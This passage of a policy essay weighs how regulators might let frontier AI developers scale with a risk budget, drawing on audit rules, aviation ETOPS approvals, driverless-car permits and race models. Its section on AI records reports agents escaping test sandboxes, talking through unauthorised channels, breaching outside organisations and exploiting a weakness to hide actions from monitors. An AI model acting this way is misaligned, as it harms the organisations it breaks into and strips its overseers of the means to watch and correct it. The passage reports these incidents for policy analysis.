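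Rinehart identifies one reason small firms may pay more for the same work. California's economists assumed that a risk assessment under the state's privacy rules takes every business 120 hours and costs $6,768 in the first year. But many small businesses have no suitable staff and would have to hire consultants. At $148 an hour, the same assessment would cost them $17,760, more than two and a half times as much. A small AI developer that had to hire outside safety specialists would face the same problem.

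A developer also needs testing time and available auditors, which money alone does not guarantee. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to examine a model before its release. If auditors are scarce, a large developer with regular work to offer can probably book them first.

### The exemption in Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the law covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, but only those with yearly revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, need an audit. California and New York use the same revenue threshold for their strictest duties.

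The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires smaller frontier developers to publish basic information about each new model, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and, from 2028, pay an auditor each year to check that they comply with the Act's framework and disclosure rules. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

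A large developer that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. If a thorough audit cost more than $3 million, a developer that cared only about money would do better to pay the fine every year.

New York originally used computing power to define a large developer but later switched to revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Revenue is easy to check and shows roughly who can afford an audit, but it does not measure danger. A developer with billions from investors and few customers could train one of the world's most capable models and remain exempt. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises against general thresholds based on company size for this reason. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly contains a finding that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk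 in future and that this may require further legislation.

The exemption would also work differently under a risk budget. In Illinois, a small developer that skips the audit saves money and can carry on as before. If allowances depended on evidence, the developer would still save money but would lack the evidence to earn an allowance. A regulator would have to give it an allowance without evidence or help it pay for the evidence.

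### The case for accepting high costs

Small developers may hardly matter here because so few companies build frontier models. The law firm Akerman estimates that the Illinois audit rule reaches perhaps a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Frontier developers also need a lot of money even without having to prove safety. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that the cost of training the largest models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027. A $50 million safety case would add 5 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion training run.

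This small group may grow. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed the Illinois computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. One company could own several of these models, so the number of developers may grow more slowly than the number of models.

Developers should treat expensive assurance as part of the cost of building something dangerous. Suppose a model has a 1-in-100 chance each year of causing $20 billion in damage, an expected $200 million a year. If preparing a $50 million safety case leads the developer to halve that risk, expected damage falls by $100 million in the first year. That reduction is the same whether the developer earns $500 million or $50 billion, so a developer that can't afford to make such a model safe should not run it.

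The same reasoning counts against demanding a $50 million safety case for every model. If a weaker model has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing the same damage, the expected damage is only $200,000 a year. Halving that saves $100,000 a year, far less than the safety case costs. The amount of evidence required should therefore depend on how dangerous the model could be, and the developer's wealth should affect only who pays for it.

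### Help for smaller developers

**Publicly funded testing** means that the evidence for a developer's safety does not depend on what the developer can afford. If the two invented developers each need a $50 million safety case, a levy of about 0.2 per cent of revenue would cover both. The small developer would pay about $1 million and the large one about $99 million. A public tester could also buy an expensive set of software flaws once and use it to test every developer's models. Central payment would make testers less dependent on the developers, as it did for the pollution auditors in Gujarat.

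The large developer would object, with some justification, that it was subsidising a competitor. A small developer that paid almost nothing for testing would also have less reason to avoid building a model that needed a lot of testing. The levy could cover basic tests for everyone and leave developers to pay for the extra evidence that a dangerous model requires.

**Shared safety cases and tools** reduce the cost of proving safety. A small developer could reuse the structure of another company's safety argument, or install the same software for monitoring agents, and test whether what it borrowed works with its own model. It would still have to decide for itself whether that model is safe, and developers would be more likely to fail at the same time if all of them used the same tools.

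Regulators could also share evidence. Illinois lets a developer comply by following a federal rule the state has designated as equivalent, so one audit might eventually satisfy both governments. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that companies already produce much of the information they would have to disclose, and that avoiding duplicate reports would lower the cost further.

Testing may also get cheaper. *EarlyEval* predicts partway through a task whether an agent will complete it, which saves computing while largely preserving the agents' rankings. That suits tests of average performance, but it would be riskier in a search for rare dangerous behaviour, which might appear only in the last steps of a long task.

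**Scaling evidence to capability** follows most directly from the argument about expected damage. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, ranging from one where auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them to one where they can rule out significant deception by the company. It recommends the first level for frontier AI in general and the second, with deeper access and a review of the whole company, for developers closest to the state of the art. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels infeasible today.

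Requiring the most expensive audits only for frontier systems would spare a small developer with a weaker model. But Brundage and colleagues define a frontier system as one no more than a year behind the best. As the best models improve, an unchanged model stops meeting this definition without becoming any less dangerous. A risk budget would therefore need levels based on what a model can do, such as finding unknown software flaws by itself.

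A default allowance would let developers of low-capability models operate with very little evidence of safety. A regulator could run a cheap capability test and assign a cautious risk intensity to every model that lacked the dangerous abilities. Suppose it sets aside 5 of the 100 units in the risk budget for these models and assigns them an intensity of 0.2. Together they could then produce 25 units of output. A developer whose true intensity was 0.05 could pay for evidence once it had grown enough to afford it, and could then earn permission to produce more.

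The regulator would have to limit the total reserve as well as each developer's share. If every qualifying developer automatically received 0.5 units, ten of them would use up the 5 units and 100 would take half of the budget. A large company might also create subsidiaries to claim several defaults. The regulator could prevent this by counting affiliates together, as Illinois does for revenue. A harder problem is that developers would gain from making a model look weak. The regulator would need to run the capability test itself, with good tools and full access to the model, which would make the cheap test more expensive.

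## Expanding and withdrawing permission as a record grows

A small developer that starts with a default allowance needs a way to earn more, and the regulator needs a way to take some back. Two existing systems provide both. US aviation rules let twin-engine airliners fly farther from an airport as their engines prove reliable, and California lets driverless cars operate more widely as companies test them.

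### Twin-engine aircraft on ocean routes

If one engine fails on a twin-engine plane, the pilots have to use the other to reach an airport. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore limits the *diversion time*, which is how long the plane would need to reach a suitable airport on one engine. The basic limit has been 60 minutes since 1953. To exceed it, an airline needs approval under rules called ETOPS, short for extended operations.

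According to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), the agency raised the limit to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 in 1988, then allowed 15 per cent extensions, to 138 minutes and, in the North Pacific, 207. The 120-minute limit opened the North Atlantic to twin-engine planes and the 180-minute limit opened Pacific routes, according to AeroSafety World (2007). Rules from 2007 allow 240 minutes or more in some situations.

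The main measure is how often engines shut down in flight. Under FAA's *Appendix K*, the world's fleet of planes with a given airframe and engine must normally accumulate 250,000 engine-hours before approval. Approval for 120 minutes requires at most 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, averaged over 12 months. For 180 minutes the limit is 0.02, and Defense Daily reports that the fleet achieved about 0.01. At that rate, a plane on eight-hour flights would average one shutdown in about 6,200 flights.

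Shutdowns happen often enough for their rate to be measured. If a fleet had five shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours, the regulator could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 0.042 per 1,000 hours, which meets the 120-minute standard. To show with the same confidence that it met the 180-minute standard, the fleet would have to fly about 525,000 engine-hours with only five shutdowns.

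They are also related to the disaster that the rules are meant to prevent. If each engine fails independently at a rate *λ* per hour, the chance of losing both on an eight-hour flight is at most about

16*λ* × *λt*

where *t* is the diversion time in hours. At the 120-minute limits, that is 1 in 12.5 million flights. At the 180-minute limits it is 1 in 52 million, because the lower shutdown rate counts twice and outweighs the longer diversion. The calculation fails if one mistake disables both engines. Airlines therefore have to limit how often one mechanic does the same work on both.

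Airlines must show experience too. The original rules required 12 months of flying the same type of plane before a 120-minute approval, and another 12 months at 120 minutes before a 180-minute approval. The FAA later accepted other evidence, such as simulations and experience with related engines, and most later approvals took this faster route. US regulators let the Boeing 777 start service with a 180-minute approval, while European regulators first asked airlines for a trouble-free year at 120 minutes. Regulators could shorten the wait because they had learned which designs and maintenance practices made engines reliable, but regulators do not yet have that kind of knowledge about AI.

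The FAA can also reduce an approval. Manufacturers must report engine shutdown rates and tell airlines how to keep them within the limits, according to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. An airline that exceeds a set rate must look for a common cause and report to the FAA within 30 days. In 2018 the FAA cut the diversion limit from 330 to 140 minutes for some Boeing 787s with Rolls-Royce engines. The engines' compressor blades could crack, and a long diversion on one engine would have put extra strain on its blades. Airlines kept flying the planes on routes closer to airports.

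Once engines became very reliable, other dangers, such as cargo fires and loss of cabin pressure, mattered more. Of 73 pressure losses at cruising altitude on one manufacturer's planes between 1980 and 2000, 33 were on planes with more than two engines. The FAA responded by extending many ETOPS rules to passenger planes with three or four engines on the most remote routes.

### Driverless cars in California

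California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires a company to test its autonomous vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to offer them to the public. Fredly (2026) reports in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* that rules approved in April 2026 require 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The company must also submit a safety case.

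Fifty thousand miles of testing is a weak requirement. If a car completed them without a crash, its true crash rate could still be as high as one every 17,000 miles, at 95 per cent confidence. Testing can rule out poor systems, but most evidence about safety comes after the state allows the cars on the roads.

The California DMV limits its risk by approving a particular kind of operation, under rules set out in *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. A permit has no expiry date, but a company that wants to cover a new area, add a type of road or raise its top speed by more than 15 miles per hour must update its safety case and, for an ordinary car, drive another 25,000 test miles. New software is not on the list of changes that need an amended permit, so a car's behaviour can change considerably under the same approval.

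After deployment, the company must report its crashes, the miles its cars drive and, for fully driverless cars, every time one gets stuck. It has to file a report even when nothing went wrong. The DMV can respond to problems by reducing the fleet, the area or the hours of operation, or by requiring a person in the car.

The state had already used such a restriction informally. In August 2023 its utilities commission, which regulates paid rides, let Cruise (owned by General Motors) and Waymo (owned by Google's parent company) run driverless taxis throughout San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after a Cruise car had collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

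On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The DMV said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, because the video Cruise first showed officials ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this. It never returned to driverless service in California, and General Motors stopped funding its taxis in December 2024.

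Waymo kept its permits and expanded to Los Angeles, and in November 2025 the DMV approved much larger areas in northern and southern California. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities. The driverless cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer with injured pedestrians. The company's update, covering 127 million miles up to September 2025, gave similar results. Waymo has an interest in the outcome, but companies must report such crashes to the federal government, which publishes the data.

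Even a record of 127 million miles provides little evidence about deaths. American roads have about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet with the same rate would have a one-in-five chance of causing none over that distance. Less serious failures provide some of the missing evidence. In December 2025, for example, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses, which is dangerous even when no child is crossing.

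### Does AI have a similar record?

Regulators can learn from engine shutdowns and minor crashes because these failures are common enough to count, they are related to the disasters that matter, and companies must report them. Society can also tolerate these failures while it learns, since a plane usually lands safely on one engine and most crashes kill nobody.

AI now produces many small failures. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 had joined the attack, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April. Breaches by Meta and Google models also came to light,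 which Irregular blamed on a shared issue. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

It is unclear how to count these failures. The Hugging Face attack could be one failure or 700. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many hours the agents ran. The number of known incidents also rose because OpenAI reviewed its agents' past activity, so a developer that never did such a review would appear safer.

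These breaches are probably related to a catastrophic loss of control, since an AI system that seized power would first have to escape its restrictions. But we have no calculation for them like the one for two engines, and they are much weaker evidence of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. An engine shutdown also has much the same significance one hour from an airport as three, whereas a more capable model can fail in new ways. As OpenAI's models improved, its figures for perplexity on a logarithmic scale fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki expects that new abilities may appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they would be.

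Reporting is weaker than in aviation. OpenAI's technical report dates the Hugging Face attack to 11–13 July, but the company did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. A legal reporting deadline would not have helped while OpenAI was unaware of what its agents had done.

The known breaches were probably tolerable, because the victims could secure their systems and keep operating. That could change as models improve, and a catastrophe would leave no chance to learn from it. A record of small failures is therefore more useful for deciding when to restrict a developer than for proving that it deserves a larger allowance.

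### What developers paused

OpenAI and Anthropic have given the most detailed accounts of what they stopped in 2026.

| Developer and date | What it stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models | Paused for two weeks; its largest planned run restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Resumed on 1 October |
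| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Anthropic, August | Some tests that gave models internet access | Tightened its rules for testing |
| Anthropic, November | Early training of its next model | Due to start in January |
| Anthropic, November | General release of some new models | Waiting for better safeguards against misuse |

The companies made all these decisions themselves, including when to resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains the August pause by citing the Hugging Face attack and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI also moved resources to safety work.

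The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). During the pause, it had teams of agents attack its own defences. The agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed after 11 days. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while evading its monitors.

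OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before the announcement, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had published a separate review of OpenAI's systems. They had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the flaws affecting its main safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

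In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced that the company would postpone early training by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No incident prompted the delay. UA.News reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, though smaller research projects continue.

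Anthropic mentioned the training delay in a document for investors in October. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders cannot check the delay, because they never saw the original schedule and will not see training begin. It accepts that something was postponed, since a false statement to investors would carry legal risk, but points out that Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough.

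Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to make future models more capable. Airlines similarly had to spend a year at 120 minutes, but Anthropic's wait is much shorter and Anthropic supervises itself. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on all frontier developers. He also wants a regulator to be able to block the release of dangerous models.

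These pauses show that a developer can stop major training and restart it within weeks, so a regulator could probably order short suspensions without destroying the company.

### Rules for suspension and restoration

A regulator first has to choose how long permission lasts. A grant with an expiry date pushes the developer to produce new evidence, because permission ends if the regulator does nothing. But a short grant makes it harder for the developer to raise money or sign long contracts. California's approach, permanent permission for a limited operation, would suit AI if the limits covered the right changes. A developer should need new approval for a more capable model, for access to new tools, and for using a model to build its successor.

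Automatic triggers make suspension less dependent on an official's courage, but they are sensitive to luck. Suppose an acceptably safe developer averages one serious breach a year and a dangerous one averages five. If a single breach triggered suspension, the regulator would suspend the safe developer in 63 per cent of years and the dangerous one in 99 per cent. If it took three breaches within a year, those figures would be 8 and 88 per cent. The regulator could investigate and impose temporary restrictions after one breach, then impose full suspension after three.

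ETOPS triggers are based on a rate, so an airline that doubles its flights is allowed twice as many engine shutdowns. An AI regulator with a fixed risk budget would also need a trigger based on the total number of breaches, since a developer could otherwise exceed its allowance by growing, without its breach rate rising.

Some conduct justifies suspension after a single event. California's DMV can suspend a company immediately for misrepresenting safety information, deploying undisclosed functions or creating an imminent hazard. The company can get a hearing within 21 days of asking, but the suspension continues in the meantime. For less urgent problems, the DMV gives 30 days' notice, and a timely hearing request delays the order until the hearing is decided. Thirty days would be a long time in AI, since OpenAI had planned to replace its leading model after about a month.

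The DMV restores a permit only when it is satisfied that the company has dealt with the problem, so the company bears the burden of proof. An AI developer could meet that burden with a few hundred clean runs if agents had escaped once in 100 runs, but it would need millions if they had escaped once in a million. For such a rare fault, the regulator would have to rely on outside experts who understood the cause and could confirm the repair. Outside experts had not confirmed OpenAI's fixes when METR and Redwood published their review.

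Prompt disclosure should reduce the punishment but should not let the developer keep taking the risk. The FAA can waive a fine when an airline reports its own violation and corrects it. If an AI developer hid a breach, the regulator could add a fixed period of suspension beyond the time needed for repairs. Cruise's case suggests why that addition matters, since the company lost its permits partly because of the DMV's complaint about the missing video.

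Models already in use need a separate rule. If a model runs on the developer's computers, the regulator can order the developer to remove the model's internet access, refuse new customers, return to an earlier version or switch the model off. Withholding a release is not enough, because an unreleased model can still cause harm inside the company. Anthropic makes this point about its own unreleased systems, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

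A developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. If such a model creates 5 units of risk a year, the regulator would have to subtract 5 units from the developer's allowance every year for as long as people used it. If the developer went out of business, the other developers would have to share a budget of 95 units instead of 100. The regulator therefore has to account for this future risk before release, when it can still refuse permission.

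### When a developer becomes too important to suspend

Airlines could send their 787s on other routes, and Cruise's passengers could take a taxi. But a hospital or software company that has built its work around one AI model may need months to adapt and test another. Competing developers may not have enough chips to serve everyone who has to switch. If customers use the model to defend their networks, switching it off could even increase some risks.

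Governments also have reasons to hesitate. A state that relies on a model for its own services is both the model's regulator and its customer. It may also fear falling behind another country. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei describes American companies as rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week pause is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

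Investors add to the pressure. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic went public on 19 November and reached a value of $2 trillion that day, before falling to about $1.3 trillion. Funds that track major share indexes had to buy its stock, so a long suspension would also cost ordinary savers money. Workplace regulators often left companies in a trusted-firm programme after workers had died, even though removal would mainly have meant a return to normal inspections.

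Performance-based allowances make this problem worse because they concentrate activity in the developer with the best record. Under the merit-share rule in the earlier example, A produces 160 of the industry's 213 units of output. If the regulator suspended A and divided its allowance between B and C in proportion to their existing allowances, B and C could add only about 95 units, even if they could expand immediately.

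The regulator can prepare by requiring essential services to keep a tested alternative and by reducing a developer's permission in steps. It can also limit how large any developer becomes. If A could hold no more than half the risk budget, and B and C shared the rest in the same proportions as before, total output would fall from 213 to about 199, a loss of about 7 per cent of AI activity in normal years. A would still produce more than three-fifths of the new total.

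## How developers respond when safety buys permission to scale

Developer A grew so large in that example because the scheme allows safer developers to produce more. A developer's permitted output is its allowance divided by its risk intensity, which is the risk it creates per unit of output. A developer that uses its full allowance therefore creates the same total risk whatever its intensity. Under the scaled uniform benchmark rule, A has an allowance of 50 units of risk and an intensity of 0.4, so it may produce 125 units of output. If A halves its intensity, it may produce 250 units and will still create 50 units of risk.

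A fixed budget is supposed to work this way, since society gets more AI activity for a risk it has already accepted. But it also means successful safety research doesn't make anyone safer. That is hard to defend if the budget is very high, as the AI Futures Project admits its own monthly cap is.

### How much of a safety gain to convert

A regulator could let developers convert only a fraction of a safety improvement into output. This fraction is the *pass-through*, φ. If permitted output is proportional to intensity to the power −φ, then risk is proportional to intensity to the power 1 − φ. The table shows the effect of halving intensity.

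| Pass-through | Permitted output | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | doubles | stays the same |
| 0.5 | rises by 41% | falls by 29% |
| 0 | stays the same | falls by 50% |

With a pass-through of 0.5, if A halved its intensity, its allowance would fall from 50 to about 35 and its output would rise from 125 to 177. The industry's total risk would fall only if the regulator cancelled the other 15 units of allowance instead of giving them to B and C.

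The merit-share rule has a pass-through above 1 because a safer developer gets both a larger allowance and more output per unit of allowance. In the earlier example, C lowered its intensity from 1.0 to 0.8 and the pass-through was about 1.9, so C's own risk rose even though each unit of its output was safer.

A low pass-through weakens the reward for safety work. Suppose each increase of 0.25 in the pass-through leads a developer to halve its intensity once more.

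| Pass-through | Times the developer halves its intensity | Output | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.2 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 4.8 | 59% |
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 100% |

The developer does no safety work at a pass-through of 0, and at 1 it does the most but cancels the whole benefit by growing. Under the response assumed here, risk is lowest at 0.5. The best pass-through would be lower for a developer that would do a lot of safety work anyway, because it needs less of a reward. Nobody has measured how strongly developers would respond.

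A lower pass-through also limits the harm from improvements that appear in the measurements but are not real. If a developer's measured intensity halves while its true intensity stays the same, its true risk doubles at a pass-through of 1, rises by 41 per cent at 0.5, and does not change at 0.

### What drivers did with safer cars

People sometimes trade added safety for other benefits even when no rule explicitly allows it. This is called *risk compensation*, and the longest-running debate about it concerns cars.

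From 1968 the United States required new cars to have seat belts and other safety equipment. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, the economist Peltzman (1975) found evidence that drivers responded by taking more risks. He recalls in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* that the rules seemed to cause more accidents but milder ones, so the number of drivers who died did not change, which would mean the added risk-taking completely offset the equipment's effect on driver deaths.

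Other researchers soon disputed this. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) cited several studies in which seat belts and the federal standards had substantially reduced deaths among people in cars. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some compensation, but much less than the direct benefit of the equipment. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated the original model with better data and found little or none. Peltzman now calls his study "a primitive piece of work", but maintains that his critics dispute the size of the effect, not the basic theory.

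Seat belt laws provide a better test, because American states introduced them at different times. If belted drivers become reckless, more pedestrians and cyclists should die, since belts don't protect them. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that belts saved lives, though fewer than the government estimated, and found no significant evidence that drivers compensated by driving less carefully. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, added 22 years of data. Laws that let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths among people in vehicles by 5 to 9 per cent. Most versions of the analysis found no effect on pedestrian and cyclist deaths, although a few found an increase.

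These reductions look small beside the results of crash tests and accident reports. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, note that estimates from such studies put the share of deaths prevented by seat belts at 40 to 60 per cent, while studies of whole states or countries find about 10 per cent. They argue that the higher estimates don't account for changes in driving or for careful people being more likely to wear belts.

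The gap exaggerates how much drivers compensate, because a law changes the behaviour of only some of them. Suppose a belt prevents 45 per cent of deaths and a law raises belt use from 50 to 70 per cent. Deaths would then fall by about 12 per cent even if nobody drove differently. A fall of 5 to 9 per cent therefore fits partial compensation. It would imply that drivers cancel most of a belt's benefit only if the law raised belt use by much more than 20 percentage points.

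The evidence for complete compensation is stronger for other equipment. Purdue News describes a study that followed the same drivers in Washington State for five years from 1992, as airbags and anti-lock brakes became common. Riskier driving cancelled the modest benefits of both. In Germany, an analysis of past crashes had predicted that anti-lock brakes would prevent 10 to 15 per cent of severe ones. But when Munich taxi drivers were randomly assigned cars with or without these brakes, the two groups had similar overall crash rates, though different types of crash. Detecting a 10 per cent difference takes a large number of crashes, so this result does not rule out a small benefit.

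Racing drivers also seem to have offset safety improvements by taking more risks. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examined Formula One between 1963 and 1973 and estimated that, on average, safety changes left the number of driver casualties the same. This may be the closest of these cases to AI development, because racing drivers compete for a prize and gain directly from going faster.

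Evidence from outside motoring is mixed. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* found that people stood nearer to someone in a mask, but that this offset the mask's protection only partly, if at all. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites one cycling study that found helmets had no effect on speed and another that found men, but not women, rode faster with a helmet. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) had people wear an eye-tracking device mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. The helmet group took more risks in a laboratory task in which a helmet offered no protection.

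### Do people aim for a fixed level of risk?

The psychologist Wilde (1982) went further than Peltzman, arguing in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* that the accident rate ultimately depends only on a population's target level of risk. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), the theory holds that people choose this target by weighing the benefits of safe and risky behaviour, then become more or less careful until they reach it. If so, safer equipment would have no lasting effect on the number of deaths, which amounts to a pass-through of 1 for everybody.

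Supporters point out that American road deaths per head showed no clear trend between 1927 and 1987. Deaths per mile fell by about 3 per cent a year between 1920 and 2010, according to Maheshri and Winston, but people drove many more miles. That resembles full pass-through, but rising incomes and new roads would have led to more driving even if cars had stayed equally dangerous. A steady rate of deaths per head therefore doesn't show that anyone was aiming for it.

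Wilde, Robertson and Pless, in *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, also debate evidence from countries that switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Accidents fell for a while and then returned, as drivers realised that the roads were less dangerous than they had feared. This shows that drivers respond to the danger they perceive, which is a weaker claim than Wilde's theory. The seat-belt laws count against his theory, since their effect lasted for years.

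AI developers may offset safety gains with extra risk more than drivers do. A reckless driver can die in a crash, while a developer bears only part of the harm from a catastrophe and keeps most of the profit from growing. Drivers may also fail to notice a safety feature, whereas a developer with a risk allowance knows exactly how much more it may produce.

### How developers choose safeguards

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes two kinds of developer that might adopt a new safeguard. A "rushed reasonable developer" cares about the risks but has to move quickly, perhaps because a dangerous competitor is a year behind. It picks the safeguards that reduce risk most for the burden they impose. If a safeguard becomes less burdensome, the developer can be both safer and faster, and will probably take some of each, so its natural pass-through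 would be between 0 and 1.

The other kind of developer cares less about the risks but is under pressure from employees, outside assessors or governments. It chooses the measures that satisfy these groups at the lowest cost, even if others would reduce risk more. A performance-based allowance would push this developer towards whatever lowers its measured intensity most cheaply.

In principle, a limit on the yearly probability of an AI takeover would solve this problem, because only a real reduction in risk would help a company meet it. Redwood Research doubts that this will work in practice. It expects companies to impose a takeover risk of roughly 10 or 20 per cent a year, and thinks a government that believed this would take much more drastic action than setting a limit. If a company appeared to meet a low limit, the assessment would most likely be inaccurate. With full pass-through, the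 regulator would then let the company grow based on that inaccurate assessment.

### A race in which rivals respond

A developer that gets permission to grow also changes what its competitors do. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model this as a race to build a powerful but potentially disastrous AI system. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance, *X*ₚ, and safety, *X*ₛ. The results are

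performance: *p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^*β*

safety: *s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^*α* × *p*^(−*θ*)

*A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and *α* and *β* measure how fast the results grow with computing power. The most important number is *θ*, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If *θ* is 1, doubling performance halves safety unless the developer spends more on safety. Safety, *s*, is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so *s* = 9 means a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one.

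Each developer's chance of winning the race, *q*, is its share of total performance. The winner gets a prize worth 1, but only if there is no disaster. If there is one, nobody gets the prize and each developer bears a cost *d*. When every developer can cause a disaster, a developer's expected payoff is

*σq* − (1 − *σ*)*d* − *w*(*X*ₛ + *X*ₚ)

where *σ* is the chance that no disaster happens and *w* is the price of computing power. Spending more on performance raises a developer's own chance of winning but can make a disaster more likely for everyone.

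Jensen and colleagues combine the developers' risks in two ways. Suppose one developer has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster and the other has an 80 per cent chance. If both can cause a disaster independently, the chance of avoiding one is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent. If only the winner's system can cause a disaster, each developer's chance of avoiding it is weighted by its chance of winning. If the safer developer has a 60 per cent chance of winning, the overall chance of avoiding disaster is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 86 per cent.

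The model produces four main claims about what a regulator or supplier can achieve by changing the price of computing power.

When the developers are identical, raising the price of computing power for all of them makes the race safer only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and a developer doubles its computing power for both safety and performance work. If *θ* is 1.5, its odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 16 per cent, because the extra safety work doesn't fully offset the difficulty added by better performance. A higher price would therefore help. If *θ* is 0.5, the odds rise by 19 per cent, so a higher price would do harm.

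A regulator can make the race as safe as it likes by subsidising one developer's computing power heavily enough, as long as a disaster would leave the developers worse off. The others can no longer compete, so the subsidised developer can spend freely on safety. A small subsidy can make the race less safe. The claim about large subsidies depends on the prize staying the same size, and would not strictly hold if developers also valued more performance for its own sake.

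**A subsidy for the more productive developer.** Subsidising the developer that gets more performance from the same computing power is better than subsidising its rival when *θ* is high enough, because the larger lead reduces the pressure to race. When *θ* is low and both developers can cause a disaster, subsidising the rival is better. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the more productive developer is the better choice whenever *θ* is above −1. However, in the example Jensen and colleagues show, subsidising neither developer is safest when *θ* is very high.

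**A subsidy for the more safety-conscious developer.** Here, a developer is more safety-conscious if it believes safety is harder to achieve. If only the winner of the race can cause a disaster and the developers' beliefs differ enough, subsidising the more safety-conscious developer is better than subsidising its rival. This does not hold when both can cause a disaster. It can also fail when their beliefs are fairly similar, and subsidising a developer that is only slightly more safety-conscious often makes the race less safe.

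Such a subsidy can backfire because the rival cuts corners to keep up. Take two developers that can each cause a disaster, using invented figures:

| Help for the careful developer | Its chance of avoiding disaster | Rival's chance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Small | 96% | 86% | 83% |
| Very large | 99.5% | 98% | 98% |

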